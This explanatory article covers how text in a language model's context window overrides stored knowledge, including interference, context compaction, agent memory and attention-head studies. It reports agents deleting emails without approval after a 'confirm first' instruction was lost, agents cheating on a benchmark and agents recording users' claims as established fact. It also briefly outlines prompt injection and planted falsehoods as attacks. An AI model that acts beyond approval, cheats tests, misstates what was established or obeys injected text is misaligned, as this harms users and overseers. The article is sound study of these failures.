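# How text in the context window overrides what a language model knows

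## Stored knowledge, context and the meaning of working memory

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, so when someone asks it a question, the continuation is the answer. That answer depends on facts the model learned in training and on the text it is given at the time, known as the context. Usually the two agree, or the context supplies information the model lacks. When they disagree, the model often follows the context, and it can do so even when the context is false and the model had just answered correctly.

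When asked who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a model that has stored the fact answers Stanley Kubrick. If the prompt (the text submitted to the model) first repeats "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey" several times, a model that follows the text instead will answer Hitchcock. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) used this sentence as the pattern for a set of prompts in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*. The example for which they print answers asks for Rambo's first name. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, switched from the right name to a wrong one after the prompt had repeated a falsehood.

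Nobody had retrained or edited either model between the two answers. The answer could still change because of what a model consists of.

### Tokens, weights and attention

A model reads and writes tokens, which can be short words, such as "cat", or parts of longer ones. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in a Gemini model is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words.

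A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute, from the tokens so far, a probability for every possible next token. Mistral-7B has about seven billion weights and LLaMA-2-13B about thirteen billion. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the actual next token more probable. The weights come to encode facts as a by-product. For example, they together make "Kubrick" a probable continuation of a question about who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although no line in a file records that fact.

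Write x for the context, θ for the weights, and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product, one factor per token:

p(y | x, θ) = p(y₁ | x, θ) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, θ) · … · p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x, θ)

The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Typing a false sentence into the prompt changes the text x but not the weights θ, because the program reads the weights without changing them when it answers a question. Changing them takes more training, such as fine-tuning, which Anthropic's *Glossary* defines as further training of an existing model.

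What lets x act on the answer is attention. At each token the network computes a list of numbers q, the query, which stands roughly for what information would be useful at this point, and for the token itself and each one before it another list k, the key, which stands for what that token has to offer. A component called an attention head compares the query with every key and turns the matches into shares:

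aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The head then collects information from the tokens in proportion to their shares. Since the shares add up to one, a larger share for one stretch of text leaves less for the rest. Other parts of the network process each token separately and add information stored in the weights during training. Both contributions go into the same running total, from which the network computes the probability of the next token. A single calculation therefore weighs "Kubrick" against "Hitchcock", and no separate step looks up the fact and checks the text against it. The network computes the shares anew for each context and does not keep them afterwards.

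### What it can mean to overwrite knowledge

Stored knowledge here means what a model answers with no supporting text. Fastowski and Kasneci measured it by asking each model 1,000 trivia questions; GPT-4o answered 79 percent correctly and LLaMA-2-13B 43 percent. The measure varies somewhat between runs. When they asked LLaMA-2-13B the questions it had answered correctly a second time, still with no added text, it missed about 17 percent of them. Some of the errors such a model makes after reading a false sentence would therefore have happened anyway, and a careful experiment subtracts them.

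It is therefore imprecise to say that the text overwrites the model's knowledge. The output changes while the text is present, but θ stays the same. This can be confirmed by asking again in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation. If the model answers Kubrick again, the fact was available all along. A new chat window does not always provide a fresh context, because some assistants save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, and the notes may include the falsehood. A company may also train a later model on old conversations. That model's weights do differ, but because of a separate process that the falsehood in the prompt did not trigger.

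False adoption means that the model gives the specified false answer to a question it had answered correctly before. A model that sees the Hitchcock sentence and replies "Ridley Scott" is wrong but has not adopted the false answer. A study that reports only accuracy does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

Most of these models' usefulness also comes from their readiness to follow text. A model given five invented words with their English meanings can translate a sentence that uses them. Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from examples or information in the context, with no change to the weights. The worked examples that people supply are called demonstrations. A model that takes Hitchcock for the director is doing much the same thing as one that learns the invented words.

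Text in the context often should override a model's stored knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, with stored knowledge that ends on May 18, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. If a company changed its chief executive in August, the model can give the right name only by relying on a document in its context rather than its stored knowledge. A contradiction between the context and stored knowledge is called a knowledge conflict, a term that also covers contradictions between two parts of the context.

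In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule for such cases. A model should prefer the context when it contains information that is relevant to the task and contradicts what the model has memorised, and it should ignore context that is irrelevant to the task. They found that Google's T5 and PaLM models could do poorly at both, and that larger versions did no better, so they devised a form of training to correct this. The rule is sensible for a company that wants answers based on its own documents, but it requires the text only to be relevant, not true. By the first half of the rule, "Hitchcock" is the right answer to the opening question. That might suit a novelist writing an alternative history of cinema, but it would badly serve a student who had pasted in an inaccurate web page. Whether an override is a fault depends on where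 the text came from and what the person wanted, which can't be determined from the false sentence alone.

### The comparison with human working memory

Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers, describes the context window as a "working memory" that holds all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. This memory is separate from the data the model was trained on. The term comes from psychology, where it means the store in which a person keeps what a current task requires, such as a subtotal in a long sum. Human working memory has room for only a few items, and older items interfere with newer ones, so a waiter whose table has changed its order twice may bring the first version. People can also update it selectively, as when a waiter forgets the first order after hearing the second.

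A context window is also limited, though its limit is far larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for the input and 128,000 for the answer. TrustList gives the same figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 1 million tokens for a model the company released in September 2026. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Google's documentation also gives one million for Gemini 4 Neon, released in November. The related Gemini 4 Argon has a single window of that size for the input, the model's intermediate reasoning and the answer, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*. By Google's rule of thumb, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. In 2023, Anthropic's *100k context windows* advertised a tenth of that, 100,000 tokens, as enough for hundreds of pages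 of technical documentation.

A model's context window can differ from that of a product built on it. Programmers who call Claude Opus 4.8 directly get a million tokens, while subscribers who use it in the chat application get 500,000, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) relayed complaints from a couple of users that Gemini's chat application lost track of things long before reaching the million tokens Google advertises to paying customers.

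The context window differs from human working memory in capacity, since no one can keep 700,000 words in mind at once. It also differs in decay, because text stays in the context unchanged until software removes it. Even so, the model may not use that text. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot".

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, argue that the counterpart of working memory in a model is its resistance to interference, and that the number of tokens that fit in the context window is a poor guide to it. In their example, a patient's blood pressure is recorded as 120, then 128, then 125, and the model is asked for the latest reading. The last entry is easy to find, but the earlier readings look just like it. As Wang and Sun added more superseded entries, models increasingly reported old values. Models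 with more weights scored higher on resistance to interference, and the length of the window made no significant difference.

Interference also affects people, but their decline in accuracy levels off. Psychologists attribute this to people's ability to break the link between a cue and its outdated value before they learn the new one. The models' accuracy kept falling, and labelling the earlier entries as out of date hardly helped. Wang and Sun hypothesize that models have no equivalent way to break this link, though their evidence about people comes from earlier laboratory studies. The hypothesis fits how models work, because a model cannot delete a token from its context and can only give it a smaller share of attention.

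The model has one advantage over a person, because text in its context has no effect on it once the context is gone. Information in a person's working memory can pass into long-term memory, so someone who has read ten times that Hitchcock made the film may half believe it a month later.

### Who writes the context

The context window holds more than the question the user typed. Anthropic's list of what counts toward it includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message in the conversation, documents, images, tool results, tool descriptions, and the model's own output. The user is therefore only one of several sources of what the window contains.

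When a model browses the web, the text of the pages it opens enters its context, and the user may not know who wrote them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system picks documents from a collection and places them in the context before the model answers, so anyone who can add to the collection could write part of the context. A tool that reads an inbox may also return messages from strangers.

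Each of the model's replies becomes part of the input for the next turn, and in recent Claude models the reasoning behind earlier replies also stays in the context by default. Later answers may therefore rely on an early wrong answer, just as they may rely on any other text in the context. If the conversation approaches the limit of the window, Anthropic's software can replace the older part with a summary. If the summary contains a mistake, the model no longer has the original text to check it against.

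All the text in the context window reaches the network as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where a user's message ends and a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give some sources more authority than others. But this priority is only a learned habit, and attention can still draw on a stranger's sentence as readily as on the user's. This creates a security problem as well as an accuracy problem. In prompt injection, the best-known attack of this kind, someone hides an instruction in a page or an email, such as "forward the user's messages", and the model carries it out. A planted falsehood can do harm without any instruction. A wrong account number in a supplier's document looks like ordinary information, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands will let it through. An honest error in the same document would mislead the model just as well, but an attacker can choose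 the error, word it persuasively, repeat it, and try again if the first attempt fails. IBM's *What is a context window?* lists greater vulnerability to attack as a possible drawback of longer windows, which is plausible if only because they have room for more text from more people.

### Four kinds of troublesome context

The Kubrick question is enough to tell four kinds of trouble apart, though a single passage can belong to more than one.

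*False* context states something untrue that is relevant to the question, as the Hitchcock sentence does. Any correction would come from stored knowledge or a better source.

*Repeated* context states the same thing many times, and the statement may be true. The question is whether ten copies shift the model's answer more than one does, even though the extra copies add no evidence. Repetition is harder to notice when ten websites have copied one another, because a reader could mistake them for independent sources.

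*Conflicting* context contains statements that cannot all be true, such as when one document names Kubrick and another names Hitchcock. The model may be able to use its stored knowledge to decide between them. If the statements concern an event after the model's training, it has only the documents to rely on.

*Irrelevant* context has no bearing on the question. Fastowski and Kasneci used the sentence "In the 1960s, video recorders were first developed" with a question that asks for a director. The sentence names no director, so the model cannot adopt a false answer from it. If the model now gets the question wrong, the error has another cause.

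## What a limited window drops and how earlier entries interfere

When a conversation outgrows the context window, software has to remove some of the text before the model can run again, and the removed text no longer affects the answers. While everything still fits, each outdated statement stays in the context along with the one that replaced it. In both cases, the model can repeat something the user has already corrected.

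### What happens when the window fills up

The problem is most common with agents, programs that run a language model in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file. The program performs the action, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again. One run on a hard programming test can produce several hundred thousand tokens.

The simplest response to a full context window is truncation, which deletes the oldest text. Suppose a user begins by telling an agent that a fact sheet in the project folder wrongly names Hitchcock as the director of *2001*, and that Kubrick directed it. By the time the agent opens the fact sheet hours later, truncation has deleted the correction, and only the model's stored knowledge contradicts the false sentence.

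Most agent software summarises instead, which developers call compaction. It usually does this when the window is 90 to 95 percent full (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026), though *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that do it much earlier to avoid context rot. The software pauses the task and asks a model, usually the same one, to write a summary. *RECAP* (2026) prints one such request, for a "handoff summary" of progress, constraints, remaining steps and critical data that another agent could work from. The software then starts a new context with the original task, the summary and the latest step, and discards the rest. Some systems also discard the original task message, so its wording survives only if the summary repeats it.

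At the next compaction, the model summarises a text that contains the first summary, so anything the first summary left out is usually lost permanently. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that discarded information doesn't reach the model in later steps. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the shortened context alone.

An agent can avoid some of this loss by writing notes to a file or database outside the context, but a saved correction helps only after a later step finds it and copies it back into the window. Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary, but task scores were no better than with ordinary summaries. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate published research, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

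### Instructions and corrections that disappear

In February 2026 Meta's AI alignment director, Summer Yue, described watching an agent rapidly delete an inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. An agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, the step in which the software summarised the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to resume, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

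The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 (37 percent) ended in deletions, compared with 2 (8 percent) of the 25 that kept it. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore accounts for much of the harm, but the agent also sometimes ignored the instruction when it was in context.

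In a larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction of this kind to long chats, records of tool use and research sessions. The summaries kept 17 percent of the instructions on average. Truncating the context to the last five turns preserved almost none of the instructions given at the start. Retention was higher in shorter contexts, at about 90 percent for tool-use records of 10,000 tokens. The most effective remedy used a small model to read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. This preserved more than 90 percent of the instructions.

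Stronger models also lose instructions when they summarize their context. Salle and colleagues ran agents on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. Although the agents were asked to include constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the lost rules did not cause it.

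Task scores hardly changed for the two models with million-token windows, however often the software compacted their contexts. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule that someone typed once may exist nowhere else. Records of 44 real programming sessions that included a compaction show the same difference. The next summary dropped 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, 36 percent of the instructions about how to work, and 37 percent of the statements about what to leave alone. Overall, it kept 81 percent.

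That is far more than 17 percent, but the two figures describe different situations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, and they inserted each instruction into unrelated material, where a summary could easily omit it. The real sessions contained instructions about the work in hand. The higher figure is the better guide to what a programmer will experience, though it still means that about one instruction in five is lost at a single compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary prioritises the information it needs to continue the task over the information it needs to do so correctly. If so, factual corrections are also at risk, since an agent can carry on with the wrong director's name.

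### False statements that survive

Summaries can also preserve errors. If the agent's summary reads "film: *2001*, dir. Hitchcock", it omits the fact that the name came from a doubtful fact sheet, and the next model to work from it may copy the name into a new summary. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for the way an incorrect claim persists through repeated rewriting.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (*MemDoctor*, 2026) followed such errors through the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. In one of their examples, a stored record labels a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. When someone asks for photographs of frangipani, the assistant finds the record, cites it as evidence and returns the wrong picture. To measure the effect, they took questions the assistant had answered correctly and damaged the records behind them, either inserting a plausible wrong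 value or removing the fact. They then let the assistant process the rest of the conversation and asked the questions again.

Later processing can change an answer by chance, so each case also had a control run with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. Restoring the one damaged fact corrected 209 of the 267 answers that had become wrong. Another 55 had changed by chance or also became wrong with the harmless edit, and 3 stayed wrong. The damage was worst when no other record held the fact.

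A model can also get a fact wrong when no one has tampered with its notes. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), GPT-4o mini kept notes on a user and recorded the user's favourite cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence, as a "store". In another note, it recorded that a neighbour liked MoonAura cosmetics. When asked for the user's brand, the model answered MoonAura, because the note about the neighbour was now the only one that mentioned cosmetics. A later update deleted 86 notes and left five. The only brands mentioned in the notes added afterwards were other people's, and the model confidently answered with one of those.

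An agent's notes can make a claim look better supported than it was. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In the first chat of each test, a user made a dubious claim, such as that throwing belongings away is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. The experimenters then wiped the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat, such as a request for a decluttering guide. The answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6 percent of runs where it had not.

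Agents may be more likely to save claims they would have relied on anyway, which would exaggerate the difference. The gap was still 28.4 percentage points when comparing only runs of the same task. In 38.8 percent of runs, the saved note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact. Newer models relied on the claim much less often overall. In Hermes-Agent, the rate was 70.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 15.2 percent for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models in four families, the rate was still higher when the claim was saved, at 40.8 percent compared with 16.8 percent.

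*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports a more extreme version of this promotion. When the user had never acknowledged a stored proposal, agents recorded it as confirmed information 86 to 100 percent of the time. After a user revised something, Hermes kept the outdated value in 27 to 47 percent of cases.

Retracting a claim in conversation does little to stop an agent from relying on it once it is saved in the agent's notes. In Mao and colleagues' test with the model MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent, retraction reduced the rate of reliance on the claim from 36.3 to 33.6 percent, while asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced it to 30.3 percent. Most of the saved claims were still in the notes after two such requests. Even deletion may not be enough, because removing a faulty rule does not by itself remove the entries that the agent has since derived from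 it, according to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026).

An outdated memory entry can interfere with an answer even when the correction is also in the context window. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that this could happen when the agent had recognised the newer entry.

### How old values compete with the latest one

Psychologists use the term proactive interference when earlier values of something prevent a person from reporting the latest one. Wang and Sun built a test of this for language models, called PI-LLM. The text assigns each key, a category such as "visual art", one value after another, such as Braque, Pollock and Basquiat. The main test used 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, all shuffled together. At 400 values per key, a model had to read 18,400 entries and give the last value for every key.

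Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values per key, so going from 3 values to 30 lowered it by about as many percentage points as going from 30 to 300. The larger models declined more slowly, while all but one of the medium-sized models reached zero accuracy by 400 values per key.

Adding values also lengthens the text, so Wang and Sun ran a control with the length fixed. Every key received the same number of values, either 125 or 350, and only the number of keys in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two keys, but less than 5 percent right when asked about all 46. Length therefore can't explain the decline in this control, but the number of questions also changed, and answering 46 at once is harder than answering two.

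Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, asked models for the current value of a single variable. They compared prompts that reassigned it many times with equally long prompts that did not. With 64 old values in the text, GPT-4o and models of about 70 billion weights made mistakes. The same models correctly answered every 320-line prompt without reassignments, so length alone did not cause the errors. In a similar test, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and in 331 of those it gave an old value of the right variable.

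The blood-pressure readings from the previous section, 120, 128 and then 125, show how this could happen. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. Suppose the question about the latest reading gives the newest entry w times as much weight as each older one. With n readings in the record, the chance of a correct answer is

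p = w / (w + n − 1)

Let w be 30, a number chosen only for illustration. With three readings, the model answers 125 with probability 30/32, or 94 percent. The chance of giving the newest reading falls to 30/129, or 23 percent, after 100 readings and to 30/329, or 9 percent, after 300. The newest reading still has 30 times the weight of any older one, but by then the older ones together outweigh it. The log-odds of a correct answer are log w − log(n − 1). Plotted against the logarithm of n, the probability forms an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, much like the decline that Wang and Sun measured.

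Measurements inside real models, which have many layers and attention heads, agree with the general idea. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the share of attention going to old rather than current values was 19.4 points higher than when it answered correctly. The current value was still present inside the network. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read it from the network's internal numbers, and on these failures the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent.

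This may explain why asking a model to ignore earlier entries helps so little. Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous values of a key shortly before the final ones. The instruction improved accuracy by less than ten points at 100 values per key, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. The errors now clustered just before the instruction, as though it had drawn attention to the entries it was meant to cancel. Models could identify the end of the text as the location of the answer and still fail to give it. Inserting a fabricated exchange that made the earlier entries look like a finished task worked better, but accuracy still declined as values accumulated.

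### First and last values in 39 models

A nurse may need a patient's first reading as well as the latest. Failure to recall the first because of later ones is called retroactive interference. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) compared it with proactive interference in 39 models. They again used 46 categories, with 3 to 300 values each, and asked for both the first and last values in the same sequences.

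Average accuracy on the first value was 93.9 percent with three values per category and 96.0 percent with 50, then fell to 72.9 percent with 100 and 24.6 percent with 300. Accuracy on the last value fell from about 94 percent to 3 percent. In all 39 models, later values interfered less with recall of earlier ones (retroactive interference) than earlier values did with recall of later ones (proactive interference). By contrast, people in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with the older item.

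To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj calculated an endurance score, the area under the accuracy curve:

score = ∫ A(N) d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300

Here A is accuracy in percent and N is the number of values per category. Perfect accuracy gives a score of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for last values, while Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both, with 178.4 and 170.3. For reading a patient's chart, the difference between first-value and last-value scores matters more than the size of the context window.

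The score for o1 is somewhat suspect, however. A model that was 100 percent right with three values and 0 percent right with ten or more would score 22.0 by this formula, assuming straight lines between the tested points. The smaller o4-mini has exactly the same score. Such an early drop in accuracy would be surprising in models this capable, and the scores could instead reflect problems with running the test or reading the answers.

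GPT-5's results are inconsistent. The table lists a first-value score of 186.4, with 100 percent accuracy at three values and 38 percent at 300. Even if GPT-5 made no mistakes at any level up to 200, the drop to 38 percent would lower its score by 31 × (log₁₀ 301 − log₁₀ 201), or 5.4 points, to at most 182.2. A score of 186.4 would require at least 86 percent accuracy at 300 values. Unless the calculation differed from the formula, either the score or the 38 percent figure must be wrong, and the table doesn't show which.

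It is also odd that Llama 3.2 3B has 0 percent accuracy with three values and 76 percent with 300, and that five models from three companies share a first-value score of exactly 162.5. The overall decline in last-value accuracy is still credible, because Wang and Sun found similar declines with their own tests, as did Guo and colleagues. The rankings of individual models are less reliable.

Chattaraj and Raj also classified the errors. In questions about the last value, 56.1 percent of the errors were other values from the right category, 42.5 percent were answers that gave no value, and only 0.2 percent were invented values. Wang and Sun, however, found that invented values became increasingly common under heavy interference. With few updates, their models tended to return values just before the latest, while Chattaraj and Raj found a bias toward the earliest. In both experiments, models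 confused entries they had read, and more than 97 percent of the wrong answers in the larger comparison showed no sign of doubt.

### Whether larger and newer models resist better

Wang and Sun found that larger models resist proactive interference better. Their evidence is a regression on 30 open models, in which size class and window length together explained 26 percent of the variation in scores. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49 percent of the variation for first values but only 6 percent for last values, and the 6 percent could easily be chance.

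Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to testing a greater variety of designs and more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The total number of weights in such a model therefore overstates how much of the network is used for any one answer. Wang and Sun had already noticed that mixture-of-experts models did no better than ordinary models with the same total, and often did worse. The mixture-of-experts explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing last-value scores with the number of weights in use, and Chattaraj and Raj report that comparison only for first values.

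A more basic problem is that companies do not publish the sizes of many of these models. Chattaraj and Raj assign the same size, 2,500 billion weights, to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, whose last-value scores are 99.2, 109.1 and 21.0, so comparing these three cannot show any relationship between size and score.

Meta does publish the sizes of its Llama models. In the same table, the last-value score rises from 1.0 for the Llama 3 model with one billion weights to 16.8 at three billion, 57.1 at eight billion and between 87 and 100 at 70 billion. The score for the model with 405 billion is lower, at 57.2. Size therefore seems to help among smaller models of similar design, but there is only weak evidence that it helps beyond that.

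Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025 and excluded reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, from the regression. The 39-model comparison includes models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Guo and colleagues tested later models and found that some systems no longer had trouble with simple updating. When one variable had 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly, while GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of them even after brief reasoning.

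They then made the updates depend on one another. In one type of log, parcels moved among 16 storage slots in 2,048 recorded steps, and the models had to state what a particular slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though Opus ran out of room for its answer in nine cases. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. Interference doesn't fully explain the failures, because these logs also require a long chain of exact bookkeeping. But the results show that recent models can still lose track of a current state even with the full history in the context window. The results date from September 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

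### A remedy modelled on sleep

Instructions to forget barely work, so *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes changing the network instead. The method, SleepGate, takes its name from the theory that the brain weakens some connections during sleep and strengthens others. It works on the stored keys and values that a model uses to compute attention.

A tagging component first looks for entries about the same thing and marks the older ones as superseded. A small second network, the forgetting gate, then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. In the version Xie tested, the program adds 5 × ln r to the entry's attention score. For r = 0.01, this adds about −23, which multiplies the entry's weight by about one ten-billionth. The program can run this "sleep" step at intervals or when many entries are out of date. The full design can also merge old entries into summaries, but the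 tested version left that out.

Xie trained a network with 793,344 weights, thousands of times smaller than Mistral-7B, on artificial sequences, each about a single item. SleepGate gave the latest value in 99.5 percent of cases when the item had five successive values and 97.0 percent when it had ten. Accuracy dropped to 73.5 percent with 15 values, 30.5 percent with 20 and 16.5 percent with 30, where 62 percent of the answers were outdated values. Xie's mathematical analysis predicts that accuracy stops depending on the number of updates if the gate recognises old entries reliably, so the gate was evidently not doing so by 30 values.

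Five other methods never exceeded 18 percent, even with a single value, when there was nothing to interfere. The ordinary network got 8.0 percent of those cases right and SleepGate got 82.5 percent. The comparison networks had not learned the basic task, so their low scores are weak evidence about interference. The experiment shows that a small network can learn to suppress outdated entries, up to about ten values, when its training labels them. Xie has not yet tried the method on a full-sized language model or on ordinary text, where it is much harder to tell that one sentence replaces another.

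## How attention heads choose between a stored fact and the text

When a false sentence in the text contradicts a fact the model learned in training, two answers compete, one from the text and one from the model's weights. Researchers have traced this competition inside small open models, whose weights and activations anyone can read and change. They often use a country's capital as the test fact.

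### One prompt, layer by layer

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote prompts that begin "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. A model can answer from the text (London) or from its weights (Warsaw). They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries with other countries' capitals.

The network processes a prompt in layers, of which Pythia-1.4B, the open model they studied most closely, has 24. Each layer adds twice to every token's running total:

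new total = old total + attention output + feed-forward output

Earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tracked the true and false answers through GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 117 million weights. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In the early layers, the true answer (Apple) was strongest in the running total for "iPhone", and the false one was strongest in the total for "Google". The corresponding positions in the capital prompt are "Poland" and "London". At the last token, where the network computes its answer, neither answer was clearly ahead until after the fifth layer. Attention heads then brought in information from both positions.

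The copying heads, which researchers call induction heads, match patterns. When the current words resemble an earlier stretch of text, an induction head gives most of its attention to the word that followed that stretch and raises that word's score. In the prompt, "London" has already followed "the capital of Poland is", so the induction heads raise the score of "London". Other heads use the word "Poland" to raise the score of "Warsaw".

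After the last layer, the network converts the running total into one score per token, called a logit. Since the total is a sum, researchers can work out roughly how much each head contributed to each score. Write sₕ for the contribution of head h. Then

log [p(London) / p(Warsaw)] ≈ Σₕ [sₕ(London) − sₕ(Warsaw)] + f

where f is the same difference for everything other than the heads, chiefly the feed-forward blocks. Suppose the copying heads put London 3 points ahead, the recall heads put Warsaw 2 points ahead, and f is zero. London leads by 1 point and is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as Warsaw. One more head that favours Warsaw by 2 points would reverse those odds.

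GPT-2 favored the false answer over the right one in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts, all of which it completed correctly without the false sentence. But the word "Redefine" implies that the new claim should be accepted, so GPT-2 might favor the false answer less often without that word.

### Turning single heads up and down

Yu and colleagues found one head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B that consistently favoured the memorised capital. They multiplied the head's output by different numbers to make the model give the false capital in the text instead. The best multiplier was −0.7, which reversed the head's effect so that it worked against the memorised capital. In a trial set of 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory, it switched to the false capital on 86 percent. Across all 62,992 prompts, the share of answers taken from the text rose from 26 to 86.2 percent, and the share from memory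 fell from 43 to 4 percent.

Strengthening the same head instead raised the share of memorised answers only from 43 to 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because feed-forward blocks store so much of the factual knowledge.

On a wider set of facts, such as which company makes a product, the same setting reduced both answers from memory and answers from the text, and produced more answers that matched neither, so the head was not a general switch between the two. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words, which suggests that it supplied knowledge of places rather than a broader preference for memory.

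In GPT-2, by contrast, Ortu and colleagues found that two heads, in layers 10 and 11, accounted for about 70 percent of the attention heads' total contribution against the false word. Removing both cut the share of right answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. Yet these heads attended mostly to the false word, and used information from it to lower its score.

Multiplying the two heads' attention to the falsehood by five raised the share of right answers from 4 to 50 percent. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30 to 50 percent. Strong attention to a word therefore does not necessarily make the model more likely to answer with it, because some heads lower the probability of the words they attend to.

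### What the "factual" heads do

The two GPT-2 heads helped the right answer by suppressing the copying of a word from the text, and they do this even when the word is right. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they were heads for factual recall by replacing the false statement with a true one, so that the prompt first attributed the iPhone to Apple and then asked who developed it. If the heads opposed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have reduced the share of right answers. GPT-2's share fell below 90 percent when they were strengthened fivefold and below 70 percent when they were strengthened tenfold. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70 percent at the tenfold setting, and most of its wrong completions were words such as "the" or "also".

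Boosting these heads brought back so many right answers because it suppressed the false word, so the model could copy the right one from the subject's name. The name contained the answer in 62.3 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, as in a question about who developed the Apple A5 chip. With the heads boosted tenfold, GPT-2 answered 71 percent of the prompts with such a hint correctly, but only 23 percent of those without. On 45 percent of the prompts without a hint, it gave neither the right answer nor the false word. Pythia-6.9B was somewhat better at recalling facts without hints, with its accuracy on those prompts rising from about 30 to about 40 percent.

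Campregher and colleagues also showed how much copying depends on matching words. GPT-2 gave 412 right answers out of 10,000 when the false statement and the final sentence had the same form. When they reworded only the false statement, as in "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", GPT-2 gave 2,186 right answers, though they hadn't changed any of its attention heads.

The heads' effects also varied with the kind of answer, particularly in the larger model. One head in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9B favoured the text when the answer was a location and the stored fact when the answer was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

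### Heads that do both jobs

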